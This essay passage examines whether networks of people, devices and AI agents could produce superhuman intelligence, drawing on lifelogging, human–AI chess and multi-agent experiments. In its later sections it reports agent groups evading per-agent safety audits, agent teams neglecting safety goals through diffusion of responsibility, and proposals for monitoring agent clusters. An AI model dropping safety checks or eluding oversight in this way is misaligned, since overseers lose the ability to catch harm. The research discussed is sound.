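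To show how much tools matter, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slow and tiring, and the letters came out large. He asked how commerce, government and careful argument would have developed if people had never had anything better. He also imagined a better writing tool, a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. Besides saving typing, it would let writers put down ideas in any order, rearrange them and attempt more complicated arguments.

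That is a reason to doubt Licklider's ceiling. A tool that changes how people approach a problem may also improve the remaining 15%. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) counted finding solutions to problems people previously could not solve as augmentation, a gain that no speed-up factor measures.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that every improvement in people's ability to get information or pass it on is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence, though most people who build such tools don't see them that way. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, even without a network connection.

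Vinge may have been right about the test. But those PhDs with workstations did not go on to drive progress at a superhuman pace, which suggests that a person can far outscore unaided humans on a test without being superhuman at research. Access to information has kept improving since the invention of writing, but Vinge's claim does not imply that each improvement makes the next come sooner.

### When a device counts as part of a mind

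Engelbart attributed intelligence to a system that included tools. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and Chalmers went further and argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind.

Clark and Chalmers began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second. Rotating it on screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this just to see whether the shape would fit. Most people would call it thinking if an implant did the same job inside the skull, and Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to describe using the button differently.

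Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, because the stored information guides both of them in the same way.

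Clark and Chalmers identified four features of Otto's notebook that make the case convincing. When the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it. He can easily get the information in it, he accepts what he finds automatically, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. They considered the last feature arguable. The table applies all four to newer devices.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Phone contacts | Automatic recording of a life | AI assistant's answer |
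|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person consults it whenever it is relevant | Yes | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Access is easy | Yes | Yes | Only with good search | Yes |
| The person accepts it automatically | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Often |
| The person consciously accepted it earlier | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions, except for someone unusually dependent on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Smartphones have since made such people common. In *Hybrid Memory, Cognitive Technology and Self*, the philosopher Robert Clowes describes looking up a half-forgotten drummer. He mistyped the name of the band Roxy Music, but the search engine still found the answer in 0.3 seconds, faster than he could have remembered it.

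Clowes takes no firm position on whether such devices are part of the mind. He is more interested in what is new about them, including their ability to process what they store. Otto's notebook only holds the words he wrote in it, while digital memory can sort, tag and reorganise its contents. He expects people's trust in a device, and its constant availability, to determine how deeply they come to rely on it.

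In *The Write Kind of Memory*, Popple (2026) objects that even Otto's case fails. She accepts that a mental state is defined by what it does, not where it is, but argues that a notebook does less than a memory. Biological memory reconstructs the past each time and regulates what a person believes, whereas a notebook's contents stay the same. An AI assistant that summarises and reinterprets old records is closer to a memory in this respect, but it can also introduce mistakes that its user has no independent way to notice.

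The dispute over whether devices can be part of the mind has limited bearing on a singularity. Even if Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind, he is no cleverer than Inga, who relies on her own memory. If an AI assistant counted as part of its user's mind, a good enough assistant would make the user superhuman by definition, even if the user contributed nothing to its answers. Experiments can answer the separate question of whether the user adds anything.

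### How a lifelog works

Otto chooses what to write down, whereas lifelogging records a person's life continuously and automatically so that the record can be searched and used later. Gurrin, Smeaton and colleagues described the process in their 2013 paper, *Exploring the Technical Challenges of Large-scale Lifelogging*, after seven years of experience with it.

Much of the early lifelogging research used the SenseCam, a Microsoft camera that hangs from the neck and takes pictures when its sensors detect movement or a change in light or heat. It collects thousands of photographs and tens of thousands of sensor readings a day.

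A SenseCam wearer produces about 100 gigabytes of data a year, and Gurrin and colleagues expected newer cameras to produce up to a terabyte. Eighty years of recording would take between 8 and 80 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

To index a lifelog, software has to divide the recorded stream into events and label them. A day contains 20 or more events, each lasting about half an hour, so a lifetime contains more than half a million. Motion sensors can show whether the wearer was walking, satellite positioning shows where the wearer was, Bluetooth signals from other people's phones suggest who else was there, and image recognition identifies what was in view.

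A web search can return ten links and let the user choose, but someone who searches a lifelog for a lost car needs one location rather than a ranked list of possible ones.

A reminder is useful only if it comes at the right moment. SenseCam wearers had to upload their pictures after each session, usually at the end of the day, so the camera could not remind them of a forgotten errand in time. Gurrin and colleagues preferred smartphones because the phones could analyse events as they happened.

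They also favoured recording as much as possible, since later software might make use of data that nobody could use yet. Other researchers wanted to start from the specific ways memory fails and record only what would help. For example, forgetting to do something is often a bigger problem than forgetting the past, and a well-timed reminder solves it without an archive.

### Why early lifelogs had few users

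The best-known attempt at total recording was MyLifeBits, a Microsoft project built around the computer engineer Gordon Bell. *Challenges and Opportunities of Lifelog Technologies*, by Jacquemard, Novitzky and colleagues, reports that from 2001 to 2007 Bell digitised the books he had read, his music, his memos and photographs from a wearable camera. He also experimented with recording and sorting his conversations. Clowes describes the goal as recalling any past event with total fidelity. The project showed that a determined person supported by a research laboratory could capture a great deal, but hardly anyone followed Bell's example.

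Tests of the SenseCam's effect on memory gave mixed results. In 2007 Emma Berry and colleagues reported the case of Mrs B, a 63-year-old woman whose memory had been badly damaged by brain inflammation. After reviewing SenseCam pictures of an event several times, she could recall about 80% of it, compared with 49% after using a written diary. She still remembered the photographed events after three months without seeing the pictures, but she forgot the diary events within a month.

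Healthy people benefited less. Also in 2007, Abigail Sellen and colleagues found that SenseCam pictures helped students recall their days, but the effect faded considerably within three months. The students also inferred some events from the pictures rather than remembering them. A photograph of a lunch can revive the memory of it, or it can lead the person to conclude that they must have been there.

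The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Mrs B looked at her pictures repeatedly and started with almost no memory of the events. But a single patient can't show how well the method works in general. Together, the studies suggest that a lifelog can be a valuable treatment for amnesia but do little for a researcher with a normal memory.

Bush had written that a record must above all be consulted, but people mostly didn't consult theirs. When Daniela Petrelli and Steve Whittaker asked people with large digital collections to choose objects at home that held memories for them, fewer than 2% of the objects they chose were digital. Whittaker and Vaiva Kalnikaite found that people ignored even an accurate and complete recording of a conversation if they thought they could remember it unaided. Lecture recordings, which ought to be among the most useful, did not significantly improve students'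 grades.

The Narrative Clip and the Autographer, two small cameras that took pictures automatically, went on sale around 2013, and by the end of 2016 both makers had announced that they were closing. Computerworld's *Lifelogging is dying, right?* describes early lifelogging as difficult, time-consuming and not very effective. Of the 52 works on the ethics of lifelogging that Jacquemard and colleagues reviewed, 26 raised concerns about privacy and 13 about people losing the ability to forget.

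### What language models changed

Early lifelogs needed a separate program for almost every kind of label, and a user who knew what to search for. A language model can summarise a meeting transcript, answer questions about it in ordinary words and draft the email that someone promised to send. Gurrin and colleagues wanted software to write a short narrative of each event, and general-purpose models can now do this. In that respect, their case for recording everything looks better than it did in 2013, because old recordings that nobody had time to label may now be searchable.

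Wearable devices returned with a different purpose, as conversation recorders and AI assistants. Limitless sold a pendant that recorded and summarised its wearer's conversations, and Meta bought the company in December 2025. Earlier that year, Amazon had bought Bee, which made a similar device for the wrist. Meta also sells Ray-Ban glasses with a camera, microphones and an AI assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at.

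Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, explained the strategy in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals, and he contrasted this with using superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. He expected people's main computers to be glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears.

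In the letter, Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves. So although the device is personal, he expected its intelligence to come from this self-improvement. Better glasses would give the AI more information, but they wouldn't make it superintelligent.

Personal agents can act for their users, which the SenseCam could not. Meta's agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million account holders in the US and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). OpenAI launched its own agents, Dots, in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, without waiting for a request each time.

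Those are early numbers, and setting up an account doesn't mean using it every day. OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, so for most people AI is still something they ask questions of. Otto looked up an address and then walked to the museum himself, but an agent can act on its own initiative, which changes the relationship more than a better search engine would.

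### Munkittrick's cybernetic singularity

Well before any of these products existed, the writer Kyle Munkittrick argued that people and their devices would reach a singularity together. *The AI Singularity is Dead; Long Live the Cybernetic Singularity* (Munkittrick, 2011) responded to a debate about whether AI could improve itself explosively. He thought both sides had forgotten about humans. His argument has four main premises.

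**Smartphones are already external brains.** They store and find information that their owners would otherwise have to remember, as writing and calculation aids have done throughout history. This premise has held up well since 2011, as people now rely on phones more and the phones can do more.

Munkittrick compared the complementary abilities of people and computers to the two halves of the brain. He likened people to the right half, which he associated with imagination and abstraction, and computers to the left half, which he associated with calculation and logic. Neuroscientists reject this popular picture of the brain because both halves contribute to both kinds of thinking. The comparison was still a fair summary of what computers could do in 2011, but it no longer is, because AI systems now write stories, design software and find original mathematical proofs.

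Munkittrick also thought it pointless to build AI that does what people already do well. Companies evidently disagree, since they can save on wages by automating that work.

Better interfaces would gradually connect devices more closely to the nervous system, until neither an observer nor the user could tell where the person ended and the computer began. Munkittrick called the perfection of this interface the singularity. But a seamless interface to an ordinary computer would not produce superhuman intelligence, and an AI could be superhuman without such an interface.

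Interfaces improve in small steps. If they set the pace, there would be no sudden takeoff, no augmented person would get far ahead of the others, and a human able to make ethical decisions would remain at the centre. This doesn't follow if the computer improves through its own loop, because a person can use the same glasses for a year while the AI behind them becomes several times as capable.

Much of the rest of the argument depends on the second premise, because people have a reason to stay at the centre of the system only while they contribute something it needs. Munkittrick's evidence for the premise was chess.

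### What happened in chess

Vinge proposed in 1993 that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, hoping this would do for intelligence amplification what computer entries had done for AI. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played the first prominent match of this kind in 1998. He and Veselin Topalov each used a computer, and they drew 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0. The computers removed much of his advantage, which lay partly in calculating tactics.

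*The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a 2005 online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and programs. Teams of people with ordinary computers beat even the strongest machines, and the winners were two American amateurs who used three computers at once. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the programs had mattered more than chess skill or computing power. The tournament was good evidence for Munkittrick's claim that a human with a computer was far better than either alone.

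Over the following decade, the programs caught up. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and drew the rest. Commentators admired its long-term strategy, an ability that Munkittrick had attributed only to people. The best programs now have ratings above 3,500, while the highest human rating ever is 2,882. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of 600 points would normally mean that the weaker player scores about 3% of the points.

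A partner that weak can seldom tell when the program is wrong. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, most games between leading players now end in draws. The players still choose the programs and decide which positions to analyse, but they rarely find a win that the programs have missed.

Simple arithmetic shows why a person who was a useful partner to a program can become useless or even harmful. Suppose a person and a program each choose between two answers, and their mistakes are independent. The person is right 70% of the time and can overrule the program. Because overruling a correct answer makes the result wrong, the team beats the program only if the person overrules its mistakes much more readily than its correct answers.

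| Program alone | Best possible team | How many times more readily the person must overrule mistakes than correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 1 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 97% | 3.9 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 42 |

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the program's. If the program is also right 70% of the time, the person can improve the results with any ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones when they disagree with it. The possible gain is up to 21 percentage points. If the program is right 99% of the time, the possible gain falls to 0.7 points. The person would then make the results worse by overruling one in ten of the correct answers they disagree with, even if they caught every mistake they could.

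### Experiments on human–AI teams

Chess might be unusual, since it has fixed rules and a clear winner. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used AI much weaker than today's.

On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The gap with the better one was modest, at 0.23 standard deviations. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI usually helped. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the AI was stronger, adding people usually made the results worse. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the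 two together 69%.

By the arithmetic above, people judging the hotel reviews would have had to overrule the AI's mistakes about 2.2 times as readily as its correct answers to improve on it, and they evidently didn't. Teams did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

Later experiments with language models follow a similar pattern. In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, barely above the 74% scored by doctors who used only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

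Part of the problem was how the clinicians and the AI worked together. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had clinicians and an AI system diagnose each case separately, and the system then set out where they agreed and differed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. Kasparov's point about method therefore applies to medicine too. But the AI scored 90% alone, so there was still no sign that clinicians improved on it, although the difference was small enough to be chance.

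Workplace experiments often look more favourable to human-AI teams. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI produced solutions about as good as those of two-person teams without it. That is a substantial benefit for the company, but the experiment did not include AI working alone, so it can't show whether the person was necessary or how long they would remain so.

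Diagnostic tests also give the AI a well-written description of the patient. In a hospital, a clinician has to obtain that information by questioning and examining the patient, so medicine may need people for work that the tests leave out. Research may need people too, because researchers aren't given a list of problems with known answers.

### Whether the human stays in the loop

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Respondents estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half used it every day.

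Seven hours is 17.5% of a 40-hour week. Scientists who spent all the saved time on research would get about 1.2 times as much done. If Licklider's 85% applied to them, preparation would take 34 of the 40 hours, and AI would have removed only about a fifth of it. The scientists estimated the savings themselves, and people judge such savings poorly, but the estimates would have to be far too low for present tools to be near Licklider's ceiling of 6.7 times.

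In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. This suggests that people are still needed at those later stages. Licklider proposed a similar division of labour, in which machines do the preparatory work and people evaluate the results, but AI now also supplies many of the hypotheses.

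People therefore still do part of the research in December 2026, but that part is narrowing. They are most useful where success is hard to check, as in designing evaluations, where METR's staff did not find the AI's designs useful. Where a computer can verify the answer, research is more likely to follow the pattern of chess. Kasparov's first match and AlphaZero's were less than 20 years apart, a short interim by Licklider's standards. The interim could last longer in research, which gives people more to do than chess does, though AI is improving much faster than chess programs did.

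A person can keep authority over a decision without improving it. Munkittrick's human at the centre could still choose the goals and refuse a plan even if the AI did all the reasoning. Waiting for that person's approval would slow the loop down and make a sudden takeoff less likely, as Munkittrick predicted, but for a different reason. His augmented humans stay at the centre because the system depends on their abilities. If it no longer does, they stay only as long as someone insists on waiting for their approval, and a competitor whose agents don't wait will finish sooner.

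## Networks of people, AI agents and devices acting as one mind

A network can combine the abilities of many people, rather than making one person more capable as a good device can. Vinge thought a good enough network might let a group of people outthink any individual. Large groups of AI agents might do the same, as might the chips in ordinary objects. All of these depend on coordination, which can improve without any member of the group becoming cleverer.

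### What "waking up" would mean

Vinge's 2008 definitions, which Gizmodo quotes, require only that a network become "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". His earlier wording sounds more like consciousness, the state of having experiences. In 1993 he wrote that large networks and their users might "wake up", and in 2005 he asked what would follow if the internet attained "unquestioned life and intelligence".

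Philosophers disagree about whether a group could be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if minds are purely physical, the United States is probably conscious, because it processes information and responds to its surroundings in complicated ways. Christian List, who accepts that companies and states can have beliefs and goals of their own, argued in 2018 that they are not conscious. A singularity doesn't depend on who is right, because a better chip designed by a group would work whether or not the group was conscious.

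A network of people, AI agents and devices may not need goals to become superintelligent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Eric Drexler's view that automated AI research could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent that plans to achieve a goal. The review also notes that a system built from specialised tools might still come to behave like an agent.

Performance is what matters, and researchers can measure it by comparing a group with its best member and with the same members working separately. If a thousand people solve a thousand times as many problems as one person, the network has added nothing, because they could have done that without talking to each other.

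### People joined by networks

Vinge's example of a "group mind" in 1993 was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that predated the web. An administrator with a broken computer could describe the fault and get an answer from a stranger who had already fixed it. Vinge thought the computer systems of the time would have collapsed under their own complexity without this help. He expected the internet to progress faster than any other form of intelligence amplification, and thought it might bring about the singularity first. He also wanted software that would help small teams stay focused and keep members' expertise separate from their egos.

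Wikipedia has since combined the knowledge of far more people. Its volunteers have written more than seven million articles in English, which cover more than any one person could know. Researchers can use it to learn what is already known, but its rules forbid publishing original research.

A network can also lose to one very skilled person. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move online and voted on it. He won in 62 moves, but the game was close. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own, so working together helped them a great deal, though it did not make them superhuman.

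In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues tried to measure what makes some groups perform better than others. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, then played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores and correlated at 0.52 with success at draughts.

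Members' individual intelligence predicted this factor poorly. Across both of the paper's studies, the factor correlated at 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and at 0.19 with the intelligence of its highest-scoring member. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and worse if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

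Later researchers disputed both findings. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) re-examined the data and argued that scores on the different tasks correlated too weakly to support a general factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did.

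The larger sample makes the factor more believable, though Woolley had an interest in the result. The dispute has little bearing on a singularity, because the factor describes differences between groups. It would exist even if every group did worse than its best member would alone.

Vinge identified a firmer limit in 2010: however good the network, there are only a few billion people. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 6 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people were online in 2025. Connecting everyone else would increase the number of participants by a little over a third. After that, a network of people could improve only by making better use of the same brains. Vinge thought the machines on the network had much more room to grow.

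### General intelligence from limited agents

AI agents are programs that pursue tasks over many steps, and a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI might first appear in a group of agents, none of which could do all those tasks alone. They call this patchwork AGI.

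A group of AI agents could, for example, produce a financial report together. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and a coordinating agent assembles the report. With enough specialists and a good way to find the right one, the group could handle almost anything. Agents might also buy skills from each other in a market, in which case nobody would need to coordinate the whole group.

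Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect such networks. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies use cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers have an incentive to build many specialised models. Agents also have advantages over people as members of an organisation. They can exchange information very quickly, they may all be copies of one model, and a single coordinator could deal with all of them without layers of managers.

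The hypothesis is weaker in one respect than it was a year ago. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues supported it partly by pointing out that single models were unreliable and mostly had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. The best models' horizons have since grown well beyond that. If individual models reach general intelligence soon, the patchwork won't be the first to do so. Even a patchwork that matched ordinary human abilities would fall short of superhuman intelligence.

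A group acting as one mind could be hard to notice. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a 2026 paper on economies of AI agents, warns that every agent in a group could pass its own safety audit while the group had general abilities that none of the audits tested. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information.

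### The large agent teams of 2026

The most impressive agent teams so far have worked on formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about 100 mathematicians some 15,000 pages to prove. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents that formalised the classification in 24 days. The work exposed 34 significant problems in the published record and produced one new result in group theory.

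Anthropic came closer to an experiment by formalising Fermat's Last Theorem twice. In September, a researcher and dozens of agents produced a computer-checked proof in 11 days. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project, and they succeeded only after the researcher moved them to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on others. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt with 1,000 agents, one of them leading, and no such platform. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database, and finished in 28.7 hours.

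That is about nine times as fast, using somewhere between ten and forty times as many agents. The comparison is rough because the second team ran a newer model, started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof, and used only a third as many output tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes. The 1,000 agents together wrote only about three times as many tokens an hour as the few dozen had. Many of them may have been waiting for something to do or for a computer to check their work.

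Formalisation suits large teams unusually well. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a system from Tsinghua University that formalised part of the same classification. The project contained 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain of statements that each depended on the one before was 458 long. If agents had to finish each statement in the chain before starting the next, and every statement took equally long, a team of any size could work at most about 30,298 ÷ 458 = 66 times as fast as one agent. The researchers measured a 4.2-fold speed-up from working in parallel.

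A team that already knows the argument can avoid much of this waiting, because one agent can assume a lemma while another proves it. Axiom's agents had an initial blueprint of the classification, and Anthropic's had their 60 statements. Researchers looking for a new proof don't know which lemmas they will need. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem thought the result showed what formalisation could now do but nothing about mathematics itself.

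Searching for security flaws is closer to discovery. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which 45 agents sharing a forum looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026) gives the results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The coordinated agents found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using about 6.5 million. Within the same code, both approaches used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The coordinated agents found about three times as many flaws per token overall, but about half of the 266 were in code that the separate agents had no instructions to search.

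So coordination did not make the search more efficient, but it did change what the agents found, since only 12 flaws turned up under both methods. The coordinated agents also chose for themselves where to look and began to specialise.

### How agent teams fail

In the same study, Anthropic found that agents cooperate well when they use each other as tools, making a clear request and getting back a clear result. They do worse as long-term colleagues with separate goals and nobody in charge.

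*Worse Together*, by Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), measured how much worse teams of AI agents did than a single agent that served everyone. In the teams, each user had their own agent, and all the agents drew on one limited resource. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four simulated settings.

| Shared resource | Measure | Team of separate agents | One agent for everyone | Team after the best fix |
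|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of jobs completed, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | Better than one agent with 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for merging code | Value of code merged, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

Larger teams often did less. With Claude Sonnet 5 and the shared budget, 66% of agents did at least some work in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. That is an average of 2.6 active agents in the small teams and 1.6 in the large ones.

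Better communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other. In 80% of the cases where they failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The fixes were simple, such as appointing a leader to rank jobs by value or telling every agent to book the appointment before ending the call.

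*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in teams with a shared goal. A manager and eight coders had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because treating 27 out of 100 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445.

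The researchers tested which goal would suffer. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. With two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap when the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, so a more capable model did not always make the problem worse.

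Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a harmful result when they saw one. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for safety, and having the manager write down the safety requirements, worked best.

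Being copies of one model can also be a disadvantage, contrary to what Tomašev and colleagues expect. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had up to eight jobs to complete. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, so they get in each other's way. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. The different numbers apparently helped the agents split up.

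These failures came from poor organisation rather than a lack of ability, and most were easy to fix once someone had found the cause. The best remedies gave one agent a view of the whole problem and the authority to act on it, which made the teams less like a crowd whose intelligence emerges by itself.

### Digital Gaia

Vinge's Digital Gaia would have no central mind. In a talk to the USENIX computing conference, Vinge (2005) described a world in which every object can identify itself, determine its location and communicate with nearby objects. Messages could pass from object to object across the world, and reality would become "its own database".

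Each device would need a sensor, a small processor, a radio and often an actuator, such as a valve or a motor. Simple rules can coordinate many such devices. Suppose four soil thermometers in a ring read 10, 14, 18 and 22 degrees, and each repeatedly replaces its number with the average of its own and its two neighbours'. After two rounds, all four numbers are between 15.3 and 16.7, and they converge on 16, the average of the original readings. No device receives all four original readings, but each can act on their average, for example by opening a valve when the field gets too hot.

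Electricity grids already use a shared signal in a similar way. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current drops slightly everywhere on the grid. A battery or refrigerator that senses the drop can respond within seconds, without instructions from a control room.

Neither example is intelligent in the sense that a singularity requires. The thermometers calculate one number by a rule that an engineer chose, and they cannot improve their own design. For Digital Gaia to do research, its devices would have to run learning software together, and communication would probably limit them more than processing power. A simple embedded chip can do perhaps 10^8 calculations a second, so 100 billion of them would match the 10^19 that a brain simulation might need, and manufacturers already ship tens of billions a year. But in a square grid of a million devices, a message that can only move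 from neighbour to neighbour needs 1,998 steps to travel between opposite corners, which takes about 20 seconds at a hundredth of a second per step.

Engineers can avoid the delay by sending the data to a data centre, where a large AI model analyses it and returns instructions. Many connected devices already work this way. The devices would then collect data and carry out instructions for an AI system, so any superhuman intelligence would be an example of the AI route to a singularity.

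Experiments could test whether the intelligence comes from the network of devices or from a central data centre. Researchers could disconnect the data centre and see whether the devices still solved problems they weren't programmed to solve. They could also leave every device running but cut the links between them. If performance collapsed, the intelligence came from the network. A network that worked out how to improve its own devices would be even better evidence, because a self-reinforcing loop requires that ability. Today's sensor networks mostly carry out tasks their designers specified in advance.

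Digital Gaia's hardware would also improve slowly, because people would have to replace billions of chips in walls, roads and machines. Vinge gave Digital Gaia as an example of a soft takeoff that might leave time to plan. He also warned that putting similar chips into everything would give a civilisation a single point of failure, and named the electromagnetic pulse from an attack as one obvious threat.

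### Why firms and states have not caused a singularity

Groups have long done things that no individual could, such as designing an airliner or running a census. In 2017 the novelist Charles Stross described companies as slow AIs that have existed for centuries. If superhuman groups were enough to cause a singularity, one should have happened long ago.

One reply is that firms aren't superhuman by the strict definition, which requires a group to beat the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Firms excel at work they can divide up, but one exceptional person often does better than a committee at proving a deep theorem or writing a great novel. Vinge, however, accepted much of the premise. He called humanity as a whole "a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and thought technology could gradually draw on it.

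Human populations once formed a feedback loop that sped up. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that for most of history, the larger the world's population was, the faster it grew. More people had more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. But each turn of the loop took a human generation, so the acceleration took thousands of years. It ended in the twentieth century, when richer societies began to have fewer children. Since then, research effort has grown mainly because countries have trained a larger share of their people as researchers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, without faster economic growth. With returns that low, the loop needs a workforce that grows faster than a human population can.

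Agent teams have a much shorter lag, as the table shows.

| Step | Firm | Team of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a trained member | About 25 years to raise and educate one, or months to hire one from elsewhere | Minutes, if there are enough chips |
| Testing a new way of organising | Years, with few chances to compare | Hours or days, with many repeats |
| Copying a method that works | Slow, because much of it is habit | Copying a file |
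| Making every member more able | Slow training, one person at a time | Months for a new model, which all can then use |

Researchers can compare ways of organizing a team of AI agents by running each one many times, which nobody can do with a company. Srinivasan and colleagues describe each team's roles, tools and connections in one file, and they ran most arrangements about 30 times with each model. At 28.7 hours a run, even Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents could repeat its project about 300 times a year.

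It is much less clear whether the gain is high enough. Davidson and Houlden estimate it at 1.2. Suppose better software lets a company run twice as many agents on the same chips. With a gain of 1.2, progress would speed up if those agents did twice as much research, but slow down if they did only 1.6 times as much because some sat idle or repeated each other's work. Progress would hold steady at 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.8, times as much research.

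No published experiment measures this figure for research. Results from other work range widely, from equal cost per flaw in Anthropic's security search to Sonnet 5 teams in which fewer agents worked as the team grew. Better organisation can raise the figure only up to a point. The Opus 5 teams that achieved 30% of the best possible result with their shared budget could improve at most 3.3-fold by organising better. Further gains would have to come from more chips or better models, and so from the same loops that drive AI by itself.

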